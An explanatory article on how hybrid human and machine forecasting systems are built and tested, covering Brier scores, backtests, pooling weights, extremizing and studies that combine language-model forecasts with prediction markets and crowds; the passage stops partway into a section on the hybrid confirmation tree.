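# How hybrid human and machine forecasting systems have performed in live use

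## What a hybrid forecasting system is and how it is tested

A hybrid forecasting system uses both human judgment and machine forecasts to estimate how likely a future event is. For example, it might estimate the chance that a central bank will cut interest rates at its next meeting, or that a ceasefire will last until June. The human judgment may come from volunteers on a website, paid analysts or traders. The machine forecasts may come from a statistical model that projects past figures into the future, or from a large language model, which is software that has been trained on vast amounts of text and can read a question and reply with a probability.

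The argument for combining human and machine forecasts is that they tend to fail in different situations. A statistical model processes a great deal of data quickly and treats every case alike, but it needs a record of similar cases and makes errors when conditions differ from that record. People can reason from a single news report, but they cannot give proper attention to hundreds of questions at once. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021) reviewed 288 publications in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* and concluded that neither approach is always better, and that which does better depends on the amount, quality and form of the data. Language models make the distinction less clear because they can also use news reports.

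Researchers do not agree on what "hybrid" means. A review article, *Hybrid Intelligence Forecasting*, lists "superior results" among the principles of the field, which almost makes success part of the definition. A wider definition is more useful for judging whether these systems work. Under it, a system is hybrid if its final probability draws on both people and machines, even if it forecasts worse than either alone. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, use the word for a language model paired with a statistical or time-series model. No person takes part in such a system, so its results are not evidence about combining people with machines.

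### From Meehl to the intelligence tournaments

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of statistical formulas. Zellner and colleagues report that Meehl and later reviewers found the formulas more accurate than mental health practitioners, although the size of the advantage varied with the type of prediction and the information available. World politics offers far fewer repeated cases from which to build a formula, and there the main advance came from combining the forecasts of many people. IARPA, the agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, invited proposals in 2010 for a programme called Aggregative Contingent Estimation, or ACE. Its goal, according to IARPA's *Aggregative Contingent Estimation*, was to make intelligence forecasts much more accurate by finding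 better ways to elicit, weight and combine the judgments of many people. Five teams competed in four tournaments between 2011 and 2015. Members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, report in *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments* that they studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, on questions such as who would be inaugurated as president of Russia in 2012. The most accurate of these volunteers became known as superforecasters, a name now used for people picked for top accuracy in past forecasting tournaments.

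In ACE, people made the forecasts and formulas weighted and combined them. A US government case study, *The Aggregative Contingent Estimation Program*, describes the system as "powered by human judgment" and credits this for its ability to handle almost any type of question. Later systems, starting with those in IARPA's next programme, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, therefore had to beat the well-combined forecasts of a human crowd.

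### Four ways to join people and machines

The simplest arrangement is to show people a machine forecast before they give their own. For instance, a chart of past inflation might include a model's projection for the coming months. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), forecasters could discuss the question with a language model in a chat window. The person still gives the final number, so the machine's contribution depends on how much each person trusts it, which nobody controls directly.

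Pooling collects separate forecasts from people and a model, then combines them with a formula. For example, if forty people average 60% on a question and a model gives 80%, a formula that gives the model a quarter of the weight returns 65%. The designers can set the weights in advance or estimate them from each source's record on earlier questions. People who never saw the model's forecast cannot have copied it, so their mistakes are more likely to differ from the model's.

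Software can also allocate human effort. It may send each forecaster the questions that suit their record, stop asking for opinions once a crowd has settled on an answer, or leave questions with plenty of data to the model. This is meant to let the same number of people cover more questions, even if no single forecast improves.

Editing a machine's forecast is the most familiar form of hybrid forecasting in business. A statistical program produces a sales forecast, which stands unless a planner changes it, perhaps because the planner knows about a promotion that is missing from the data. A person who is only shown a machine forecast, by contrast, still has to produce their own. The method in *Light-touch forecasting* builds on earlier findings that some kinds of edit are consistently accurate and others consistently inaccurate.

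Pescetelli (2021), in *A Brief Taxonomy of Hybrid Intelligence*, classifies the same systems by the knowledge their algorithms need. An "assistant" finds or displays information and needs no model of the task. A "peer" makes forecasts itself. A "facilitator" also models the people it works with to correct for their biases, and a "system-level operator" directs the flow of questions and information among people and machines. Pooling needs a peer, and allocation needs something like an operator. The taxonomy doesn't cover whether a person or a formula makes the final forecast, which matters a good deal for testing because people, unlike formulas, don't behave the same way every time.

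### The Brier score

Most studies in this field measure accuracy with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, the score is (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, if it does not. A forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

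Those figures are on a scale from 0 to 1. Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, including "no", and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale the successful 70% forecast scores 0.09 for "yes" and 0.09 for "no", a total of 0.18, which is twice its score on the 0 to 1 scale. Scores on the two scales can't be compared directly. If two systems answered the same yes-or-no questions, one with 0.30 on the 0 to 2 scale did better than one with 0.20 on the 0 to 1 scale. Halving a score converts it to the 0 to 1 scale only for questions with two possible answers. With five options, someone who spreads the probability evenly scores 0.8 on the 0 to 2 scale, compared with 0.5 with two options.

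The Brier score suits tournaments, where people might be tempted to exaggerate, because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Let *p* be the probability a forecaster believes and *r* the one the forecaster reports. On the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better, the forecaster should expect a score of *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which simplifies to (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when *r* equals *p*. Someone who believes 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

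A single question shows very little about a forecaster's skill, since a sensible 70% forecast will still look bad three times in ten. Scores also depend on the questions, so a comparison is fair only if both sides answered the same questions on the same dates.

### Backtests, simulations and live tests

In a backtest, a system forecasts questions whose answers are already known, as if from an earlier date. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replayed questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. The model forecast each question as if on the day before its market closed, and could read only Reddit posts written before that date. They scored its forecasts against the outcomes and compared them with the market's prices at the same moment.

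Backtests are attractive because they are fast. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, call forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the answers the gold standard, but add that the wait can last months or years, which is too long for comparing several new models quickly. A backtest can cover thousands of resolved questions at once. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, replayed 4,974 questions in time order, so that the weights in their pooling formula came only from questions that had resolved before each forecast date. They also required at least 31 days between the end of a model's training data and the forecast date. They still call the model's answers "hindcasts" rather than live submissions, because they cannot rule out the best-known weakness of backtesting, which is that information about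 the outcomes may have reached the model in training.

Backtests of hybrids have another limit besides leakage. The traders or volunteers made their forecasts at the time, but researchers ran the model months or years later, so the human forecasters never saw the model's forecasts. Such a backtest can evaluate pooling, but it cannot show how people would have used a machine forecast or how a planner would have edited it.

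The choice of questions also affects the scores. Ye and colleagues started from 3,427 yes-or-no Polymarket questions, 83% of which had resolved "no". They kept those that Reddit had covered well and then balanced the answers, which left 106 "yes" and 110 "no". They had a sound reason for balancing, which was to keep a model from looking good by always guessing "no". But a forecaster who gave 17% to every question would score about 0.14 on the full pool and 0.35 on the balanced set (0 to 1 scale), with no change in skill. A backtest of this kind can rank systems against each other, but its absolute scores are a poor guide to how a system would do on questions as they arrive, when no one can balance the answers in advance.

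A simulation is partly a live test and partly a backtest. It uses forecasts from a real tournament, which people made before anyone knew the outcomes, but researchers alter the data afterwards. They may combine the forecasts with a different pooling formula to find out which part of a system accounts for its score. They may also delete a random share of the forecasters, recompute the pooled forecast with and without the machine, and measure how fast accuracy falls in each case. This is an easy way to estimate whether machine forecasts could replace missing people. However, the remaining forecasters may have read comments by those who were deleted, so the reduced crowd can be better informed than one that was small from the start. Another weakness is that the researchers know the outcomes when they choose which formulas to try.

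Only a live test, also called a prospective test, records every forecast before the outcome is known, so the answer cannot leak into the forecast. People react to the machine as they would in normal use, and late data and broken software count against the system. If the organisers also assign people at random to work with or without the machine, they can attribute a difference in accuracy to the machine rather than to differences between the people. Live tests are slow and produce small samples. One may yield a few hundred resolved questions in a year, by which point the model under test is probably out of date.

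Live tests can still mislead. A team that enters dozens of versions of its system and reports the best one has chosen it with hindsight, even though every forecast was made in advance. Scoring forecasts before the questions close can also mislead. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark that asks language models and people about future events, scored forecasts on open market questions against the crowd's current estimate, so a forecaster who was right to disagree with the crowd got no credit until the question closed.

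### What counts as a gain

Any claim that a hybrid improves accuracy depends on the baseline forecast it is compared with. The average individual forecaster is the easiest baseline to beat. Individual errors partly cancel when many people's forecasts are averaged, so a crowd usually outperforms its typical member without any machine. A hybrid that combines a crowd with a worthless model may therefore also beat this baseline.

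Beating the pooled crowd is a stronger claim, and how strong depends on who is in the crowd. In the 2024 results of *ForecastBench*, superforecasters scored 0.076 and members of the general public scored 0.096 on the same questions, on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. A hybrid that scored 0.085 would have beaten the public but lost to the superforecasters. IARPA's *Hybrid Forecasting Competition* reports a 10 percent gain in accuracy over a human-only baseline, which doesn't show how the systems would have performed against a market.

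Markets are usually harder to beat, since traders with special knowledge can keep correcting the price. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, averaged the answers of 15 language models, none of which could search the internet, on 208 questions from Manifold, a market that uses play money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average had an error of 0.266. The market's closing price had an error of 0.098, but it reflected news up to the last moment. In August 2025, the training cutoff of the most recent models, the market's error was 0.132, still about half that of the models. Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues had earlier found that a group of 12 language models did about as well as 925 people in a forecasting tournament. Douven sees no conflict between the two results, because the tournament volunteers each answered at a single point in time, whereas the traders watched one another and kept updating.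 A system that matches one kind of human crowd may therefore be far behind another.

The most demanding baseline is the best single source, human or machine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments on people working with generative AI on all kinds of tasks, not only forecasting. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people without it. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone. Their earlier review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), covered mostly older kinds of AI and found the same pattern. It defines "human augmentation" as beating the person alone and "human-AI synergy" as beating both the person alone and the AI alone. The synergy standard is a little harsh,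 because the researchers identify the better performer after seeing the results, while a real user has to guess. Still, a study that never tests the machine alone cannot show whether the people added anything.

The baseline also needs the same statistical treatment as the hybrid. Market prices and crowd averages often lean consistently in one direction, and a formula fitted to past outcomes can correct this without a language model. Tiwari and colleagues therefore corrected the outside forecasts first and measured their hybrid against the corrected version. They also separate whether a language model is more accurate than the market from whether adding its forecast improves the market's, two questions that a comparison with the best source tends to conflate. Suppose a market puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and a model puts it at 55%. If only one forecast can be used, the more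 accurate source is the better choice. Whether mixing in some of the model's forecast improves the market's depends on whether the model's forecasts tend to differ from the market's when the market is wrong.

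## When combining two forecasts should improve accuracy

Suppose again that a market puts the chance of an interest rate cut at 70% and a language model puts it at 55%. One way to use both is to start at the market's figure and move part of the way towards the model's. Let *g* be the existing forecast (here the market's), *f* the second forecast and *y* the outcome, which again counts as 1 or 0. The pooled forecast is

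*g* + λ(*f* − *g*)

where λ, the Greek letter lambda, is the weight on the second forecast. A weight of 0 keeps the market's figure, a weight of 1 replaces it with the model's, and a weight of 0.2 gives 67%.

### The best weight

On any one question, the pool's error is (*g* − *y*) + λ(*f* − *g*), which is the existing forecast's error plus λ times the disagreement between the two forecasts. Squaring it gives

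(*g* − *y*)² + 2λ(*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) + λ²(*f* − *g*)²

Now average each term over many questions. The first becomes the existing forecast's Brier score on the scale from 0 to 1, or *B* for short. Let *M* be the mean of (*f* − *g*)(*g* − *y*) and *A* the mean of (*f* − *g*)². The pool's Brier score is then

*B* + 2λ*M* + λ²*A*

Unless the two forecasts always agree, *A* is positive and the score follows a U-shaped curve as λ changes. The lowest point is where the slope, 2*M* + 2λ*A*, equals zero:

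best λ = −*M*/*A*

Putting this weight back into the formula gives a score of *B* − *M*²/*A*, so the gain is *M*²/*A*.

*A* measures only how far apart the two forecasts are. Whether adding *f* to *g* improves accuracy depends on *M*, which is negative when *f* tends to be below *g* on questions where *g* was too high, and above it where *g* was too low. Suppose that for each of many central bank meetings, the market forecast *g* is a 70% chance of a rate cut and the model forecast *f* is 55%. If the bank cuts rates at 70% of the meetings, the market is right on average, so *M* and the best weight on the model are both zero. If the bank cuts at only 60% of them, *M* is −0.015, *A* is 0.0225, and the best weight on the model is two-thirds, which makes the combined forecast 60%.

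*M* can also be positive, in which case the best weight is negative and the pool should move away from the second forecast. A negative weight can help because a source that errs in a predictable direction is informative. When Douven fitted a pooling formula to the forecasts of 15 language models, nine of the models received negative weights.

### Why a worse forecaster can still help

If an existing forecast has a Brier score of 0.080 (0 to 1 scale) and a second source has an *A* of 0.030 and an *M* of −0.006, the best weight is 0.006/0.030, or 0.2.

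| Weight on the second forecast | Brier score of the pool (0 to 1, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| 0 (existing forecast alone) | 0.0800 |
| 0.2 (best weight) | 0.0788 |
| 0.4 | 0.0800 |
| 0.5 (simple average) | 0.0815 |
| 0.6 | 0.0836 |
| 1 (second forecast alone) | 0.0980 |

The second source is more than a fifth worse than the first, yet including it improves the combined forecast by 1.5%. Giving it any weight between zero and twice the best weight beats using the first source alone, but a larger weight makes the forecast worse. Here a simple average gives the second source too much weight and is worse than ignoring it.

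Tiwari and colleagues, whose study of "relative competence" applies this formula to markets and crowds, name the two comparisons. "Replacement advantage" is the improvement from using the second forecast instead of the first, −0.018 in the example. "Combination value" is the improvement from pooling them at the best weight, 0.0012 in the example. The replacement advantage equals *A* times (2 × best λ − 1), so the second source is the better forecaster only if its best weight is above 0.5, but it has some combination value at any best weight other than zero.

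Averaging a second forecast equally with the existing one improves accuracy only if the second forecast's best weight is above 0.25. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) describes a live tournament in which people and language models judged new ventures before the outcomes were known. Combining the best person's ranking with the best model's gave a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than the model's alone. Under the standard merging rules the study used, adding a weaker judge pulled the combined ranking away from the better judge's. The study did not rule out gains from people and models working together while they forecast.

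Two forecasts combined with fitted weights can sometimes match or beat a more accurate single forecast. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) took forecasts by 70 language model set-ups from *ForecastBench* and sorted them into 16 comparison groups, some of them overlapping. Within each group, they combined pairs of models that were each weaker than the best one, using weights learned on separate data. In 11 groups, at least one pair matched or beat the best model, though some may have done so by luck because there were about 70 pairs per group.

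### How shared errors limit the gain

The example can also be described by the correlation between the two sources' errors, which measures how closely the errors move together and equals 1 when they move in perfect step. Ignoring any consistent lean towards "yes" or "no", this correlation is about 0.84. The weaker source gets a positive weight if the correlation is below the square root of the stronger source's Brier score divided by the weaker source's, in this case √(0.080/0.098), or about 0.90. The second source adds so little because the correlation is only slightly below that threshold.

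The same problem limits large crowds. Suppose *n* forecasters have errors with the same variance σ² (the average squared distance of the errors from their mean), and every pair of forecasters has an error correlation of ρ (rho). The variance of a sum is the sum of the *n* variances plus a shared term, ρσ², for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the error variance of the average forecast:

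σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

Adding forecasters shrinks the second part towards zero but leaves the first part unchanged, so the variance can't fall below ρσ².

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gives realistic values for ρ. On 568 resolved questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. For members of human crowds, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier work. The table shows the error variance of the average forecast as a share of a single forecaster's error variance.

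| Number of forecasters | Error correlation 0.2 | Error correlation 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

When forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.2, combining any number of forecasters is no more accurate than combining five independent ones, and at a correlation of 0.77 the limit falls to 1.3. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and called them "remarkably low". In *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?*, Morrison and Schmittlein (1991) described the gain from adding one more correlated expert as "usually very little".

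Spiro's correlation of 0.77 probably overstates how far the models share mistakes. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, so two forecasters who both rightly say 70% will have identical errors on every question. That part of the correlation comes from chance in the outcomes, and pooling cannot remove it. The figure for people also comes from a different study, so the comparison is only rough. However, all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and the variance formula leaves out this bias. Averaging the models does not remove it, although a correction fitted to past outcomes can reduce it.

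Forecasters' errors overlap largely because they rely on the same evidence. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, modelled the correlation between judges using five factors and found that the correlation among the cues the judges used was central. This suggests that a language model reading the same news as the crowd may add less to a hybrid forecast than a weaker model with different data.

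Some experiments with pools of language models support this. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast 113 resolved Metaculus questions and scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among them. xAI's Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but leaving it out of the best team lowered the team's score the most, by about 1.7 points on a scale where a constant 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because the two made similar forecasts and either could replace the other. The researchers chose the best team after seeing the outcomes and gave no confidence intervals, so the ranking of the models is more reliable than the size of the differences. In Douven's fitted formula, too, the size of a model's weight correlated with how independent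 its errors were (0.48) and hardly at all with its own accuracy.

Aitchison and colleagues explain their result with an exact rule. The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. If two forecasters say 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the pooled forecast of 70% has a squared error of 0.09. An average always does at least as well as its typical member, but here it does much worse than the better forecaster. More disagreement doesn't always help, because adding someone who guesses wildly increases the average error as well as the variance.

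### Extremizing

With positive weights that add up to one, a pool always lies between the forecasts that went into it, even when the right answer lies outside them. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where every bias is equally likely at the start. Two experts each see one practice flip land heads, and each then puts the chance of heads on the next flip at two-thirds. The average of their forecasts is also two-thirds, which is correct if they watched the same flip. If they watched different flips, the coin has landed heads twice and the correct answer is three-quarters.

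Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts*, trace the shortfall to double counting. Each expert has already combined their own evidence with the 50% that everyone started from, so averaging the two forecasts gives the starting 50% too much weight. Extremizing corrects for this by pushing the pooled probability closer to 0% or 100%. In the coin example, this means using the starting 50% as the second forecast in the pooling formula and giving it a weight of −0.5, which moves the probability from two-thirds to three-quarters.

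How far to extremize depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps, which the person combining the forecasts often doesn't know. In *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, Neyman and Roughgarden (2021) looked for a fixed amount that would work reasonably well regardless of the overlap, assuming that each extra expert's evidence adds less than the last. With two experts, averaging improves on the starting probability by at least 71% as much as someone with all the evidence could. Extremizing by a well-chosen amount raises that guarantee to 76%. No fixed amount is ideal both when the evidence is identical and when it is independent, and they proved that the guarantee across those two cases cannot exceed 89% with two experts, or 33% with ten.

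There is evidence that extremizing can work for skilled forecasters. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) compares several formulas on superforecasters' predictions. The plain average scored 0.132 on the 0 to 1 scale, and a formula that models the overlap in forecasters' information scored 0.123.

Extremizing reduces accuracy when the forecasts share too much evidence. Suppose one expert has seen two heads, and the other has seen one of those same heads and a tail. They forecast a 75% and a 50% chance that the next flip is heads, which average 62.5%. Together they have seen two heads in three flips, so the correct forecast is 60%. Here the combined forecast should be less extreme than the average, which Lichtendahl and colleagues call "anti-extremizing".

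Pushing a combined forecast away from the wrong point also harms accuracy. Lichtendahl and colleagues give the example of Phoenix, Arizona, where it rains on about 10% of days. If forecasters with separate evidence give an average of 30%, their evidence points to rain, and the combined forecast should be above 30%. A formula that pushes away from 50% would put it below 30%.

The third danger is that the forecasts are already confident enough, so making them more extreme reduces accuracy. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tested a fixed formula that turns 70% into 81%, on the theory that language models hedge too much. The models' average Brier score (0 to 1 scale) got worse, from 0.1517 to 0.1542. If 70% was right, the change adds (0.81 − 0.70)², or about 0.012, to the expected score on that question. Douven found something similar on 94 questions that closed after every model's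 training data ended. For ten large commercial models, a plain average scored 0.312 (0 to 1 scale), while a pooling method that gives more extreme forecasts scored 0.360.

Both scored worse than the 0.25 that a constant 50% forecast would earn. Douven's fitted formula for all 15 models scored 0.241, so much of its advantage probably came from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%. An extremizing setting that suited a human crowd may therefore not suit a hybrid, because adding a language model changes how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps and how confident their forecasts are. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* adds that the setting is one more number to tune on past questions.

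### Known weights and a stable relationship

Adding a second forecast is certain not to hurt only if the designer knows *M* and *A*, and so can give it a weight of zero when it would not help. Designers have to estimate both from past questions. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) notes that good weights for probability forecasts are particularly hard to find when the history is short, while equal weights are often hard to beat. By the formula, a weight that misses the best one by some amount reduces the gain by *A* times the square of that amount. In the worked example, a miss of 0.2 in either direction reduces it by 0.030 × 0.04, or 0.0012, which is the whole gain.

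The algebra also assumes that the relationship between the two sources will stay the same. If traders started consulting the same language model, and the market price came to include everything useful in its forecasts, *M* would be zero. If the forecasts still differed as much as before, keeping the old weight of 0.2 would make the pool 0.0012 worse than the market alone.

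## Backtests that combine language models with markets and crowds

Researchers usually run backtests to find out whether a language model can improve a human forecast. Backtests also provide the past questions needed to set the weight of each forecast. The main backtests since 2024 found that combining a language model's forecast with a market price or crowd average could beat the price or average alone. The combination typically improved the Brier score by a few percent, but by almost nothing on the busiest markets.

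### An early system that trailed the crowd

*Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (2024), by Danny Halawi, Fred Zhang and colleagues, set the pattern for these backtests. Their system wrote search queries for each question, collected news articles from before a chosen date, passed the relevant ones to several runs of a language model and combined the forecasts. On 914 questions from forecasting platforms, it scored 0.179 on the 0 to 1 scale, where lower is better, against 0.149 for the platforms' human crowds. A weighted average that gave the crowd most of the weight scored 0.146, 2% better than the crowd alone. The system came closest to the crowd on questions where the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%.

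Language models have improved a lot since then. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, concluded in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems had probably caught up with the best human forecasters on its questions. That makes a model more useful as a replacement for a crowd, but pooling its forecasts with the crowd's will not necessarily bring a larger gain.

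As in other backtests of this kind, the crowd never saw the system's answers. The result also depends on the search tool excluding every article written after the chosen date, which is hard to guarantee.

### Pooling with a market price

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested a more elaborate system against prices from markets with money at stake, a harder baseline than a crowd on a forecasting website. The paper comes from AIA Labs, a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater. The system runs ten copies of a language model, by default OpenAI's o3. Each copy searches for news on its own and bases each new search on what it has already found, whereas Halawi's system wrote its queries in advance. A "supervisor" model then lists the points on which the ten disagree and runs further searches to settle them. The supervisor's revised forecast replaces the average of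 the ten only if the supervisor rates its confidence as high.

As a last step, Alur and colleagues extremize the average of the ten forecasts, using a fixed setting as strong as the one that made forecasts worse in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. This improved the average's score from 0.114 to 0.108 on ForecastBench questions (0 to 1 scale), which suggests that the right amount of extremizing has to be found separately for each system.

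The market test used 322 contracts on politics, economics and AI that resolved between 2 April and 23 May 2025. The system forecast each contract at five dates, for 1,610 questions in total. Its Brier score (0 to 1, lower is better) was 0.126, about 14% worse than the market price's 0.111. The weighted average of the two with the lowest Brier score gave the system a third of the weight, with a 95% interval from 12% to 47%. When the weights for each question were fitted on all the other questions, the average scored 0.106, about 4% better than the price alone.

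As a check, the pooling formula gives nearly the same answer. The replacement advantage is 0.1106 − 0.1258, or −0.0152, and the best weight is 0.33. Since the replacement advantage equals *A* × (2 × 0.33 − 1), *A* must be about 0.045. The gain at the best weight is then 0.33² × 0.045, or 0.005. An *A* of 0.045 also means the system and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points.

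It is uncertain whether the 4% gain would hold in live use. Because the test left out only one question at a time, the weights could still be fitted using questions that resolved later, which nobody forecasting in April 2025 could have done. The 1,610 questions depend on only 322 separate outcomes, and the report gives no confidence interval for the pool's gain. The test also counted a market as liquid if as few as 5,000 contracts traded over its whole life. If each contract pays one dollar, that is at most $5,000 of trading, far less than large election markets attract.

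Alur and colleagues ran a small live test. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, the system forecast 250 open markets without access to their prices. By 26 August, 64 of these had closed. The system scored 0.100 on them and the market 0.111 (0 to 1 scale), a difference too small to distinguish from luck with so few outcomes. Markets that close within days of a forecast are also atypical. The live test did not combine the system's forecasts with market prices, so the evidence for doing so comes entirely from the backtest.

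### Learning the weights in time order

Tiwari and colleagues more closely reproduced what a forecaster could have known at the time. Their 4,974 questions came with forecasts from two prediction markets, Polymarket and Manifold, from crowd forecasting sites, and from statistical models of economic, conflict, weather and web data. They added forecasts from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b and two of Meta's Llama models, all openly available. Each model received only the question, the date and the rules for deciding the answer, without access to web search or the existing forecast.

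For each new question, the method learns its weights in several steps:

1. It collects the earlier questions whose outcomes were already public on the forecast date.
2. It finds the weights on the existing forecast and the four models that would have given the lowest squared error on those questions. The weights must add up to one, but some can be negative.
3. It repeats the fit using only earlier questions from the same source, such as Polymarket.
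4. It blends the two sets of weights. If the source has *n* resolved questions, its own weights count for *n*/(*n* + 50) of the blend. With 50 questions, that is half, and with 450 it is 90%.
5. It computes the pooled forecast, cuts off anything below 0% or above 100%, and adjusts the result according to how often the pool's earlier forecasts at that level came true.

The method leaves the existing forecast unchanged until 150 questions have resolved. A source with a short record can produce extreme fitted weights by chance, a common problem that the blending in step 4 protects against.

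The baseline, the existing forecast corrected for its own past errors, scored 0.0757 on a scale from 0 to 1 where lower is better. The best of the four models scored 0.0946, 24.94% worse than the baseline. The pool scored 0.0732, 3.35% better than the baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.80% to 4.90%. That gain of 0.00254 is about what a forecaster who was always five percentage points away from the right probability would gain by correcting the error, because 0.05² is 0.0025.

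Part of the gain came from using different weights for each source, since a single set of weights for all of them gave an improvement of 1.91%. More flexible methods, including one that let the weights vary with features such as the time left before resolution, reached 3.57%, but the difference from the simpler pool was too small to detect. Correcting the existing forecasts with another standard technique improved the baseline to 0.0756 and slightly reduced the pool's lead, to about 3.1%.

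They also tested whether the models' stated confidence predicted when the models would beat the existing forecast. They measured this with AUC, which here is the chance that a model was more confident on a question where it beat the existing forecast than on one where it lost. Random guessing scores 0.5, and the four models' stated confidence scored between 0.46 and 0.50. A prediction based on how each model had done on earlier questions reached 0.68. This is a good reason to weight a model by its track record and ignore its stated confidence.

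### Where the gain was largest and smallest

The average of 3.35% hides large differences between sources.

| Source of the existing forecast | Questions | Existing forecast, corrected (Brier, 0 to 1) | Pool (Brier, 0 to 1) | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 1,904 | 0.0601 | 0.0597 | 0.6% |
| Manifold | 1,037 | 0.0731 | 0.0694 | 5.1% |
| Crowd questions from ForecastBench | 912 | 0.0582 | 0.0552 | 5.2% |
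| INFER, a crowd forecasting site | 601 | 0.0716 | 0.0668 | 6.7% |
| Statistical models | 520 | 0.1737 | 0.1691 | 2.7% |

Polymarket supplied 38% of the questions but only about 6% of the total gain. The interval for its gain of 0.00038 includes zero, unlike the intervals for Manifold and the two crowd sources. Manifold's use of play money may explain some of the difference. Without the questions that had only statistical forecasts, which involve no human judgment, the gain was 0.00229, a little below the headline figure.

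Tiwari and colleagues also compared questions by participation. They ranked the questions within each market or crowd source by trading activity or number of forecasters and split them into four equal groups. For each group, they averaged the total weight of the four language models. In a separate test, they fitted one weight per group to the earliest 80% of its questions and measured the gain over the uncorrected human forecast on the latest 20%.

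| Participation | Average weight on the models in the main pool | Gain in the separate test (Brier, 0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.202 | 0.00199 |
| Second quarter | 0.149 | 0.00133 |
| Third quarter | 0.083 | 0.00070 |
| Highest quarter | 0.029 | 0.00015 |

The models' weight falls from 0.202 to 0.029 in busier markets because the busier questions tended to come at times when the models' fitted weight was lower. The method sets weights by source and date, not by participation, and each group contains about the same mix of sources. The gains in the separate test are better evidence of whether the models help less in busy markets, because each group there has its own weight. Those gains also fall steadily as participation rises, and in the busiest quarter the interval includes zero.

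The most likely explanation is that a busy market already reflects most of what a language model could add. But participation was not randomly assigned, and busy markets may differ in other ways, such as their subjects or how close they are to settling.

The training data of the Llama models ended in December 2023 and that of the gpt-oss models in June 2024, while the questions ran to the end of 2025. Without search, the models had no information about recent events. They probably contributed general knowledge about how often events of a given kind happen, which a handful of traders might neglect but a large market would not. This backtest cannot show whether a model that can search might add more to a busy market or find only news that the traders had already read.

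### The later test period

Tiwari and colleagues settled the method on questions up to the end of 2025, skipped eight weeks, and tested it on 1,173 questions dated from 26 February 2026, none of which shared an underlying event with the earlier set. The gain was 0.00227 on the 0 to 1 scale, about a tenth smaller than the 0.00254 in the development period. Its 95% interval ran from −0.00040 to 0.00494, which is consistent with no gain and also with one nearly twice the size of the development gain. The researchers estimate that they would have needed about 1,800 separate events to confirm an effect this small, and they had 947.

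A live test would face the same problem, since it could take several years to collect enough resolved questions to confirm a 3% improvement.

The researchers produced the models' forecasts for both periods afterwards, so the later period was not a live test either. OpenAI released the gpt-oss models in 2025, so nobody could have used them on a question that closed in 2024. Tiwari and colleagues also left out the cost of running the models and the time they take to answer, both of which matter to a trader who wants to act before the price moves.

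### Sending disagreements to a second person

Choosing weights requires a record of resolved questions, which a new system does not have. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that needs no weights. A person and a machine each answer "yes" or "no" without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final, and otherwise a second person decides.

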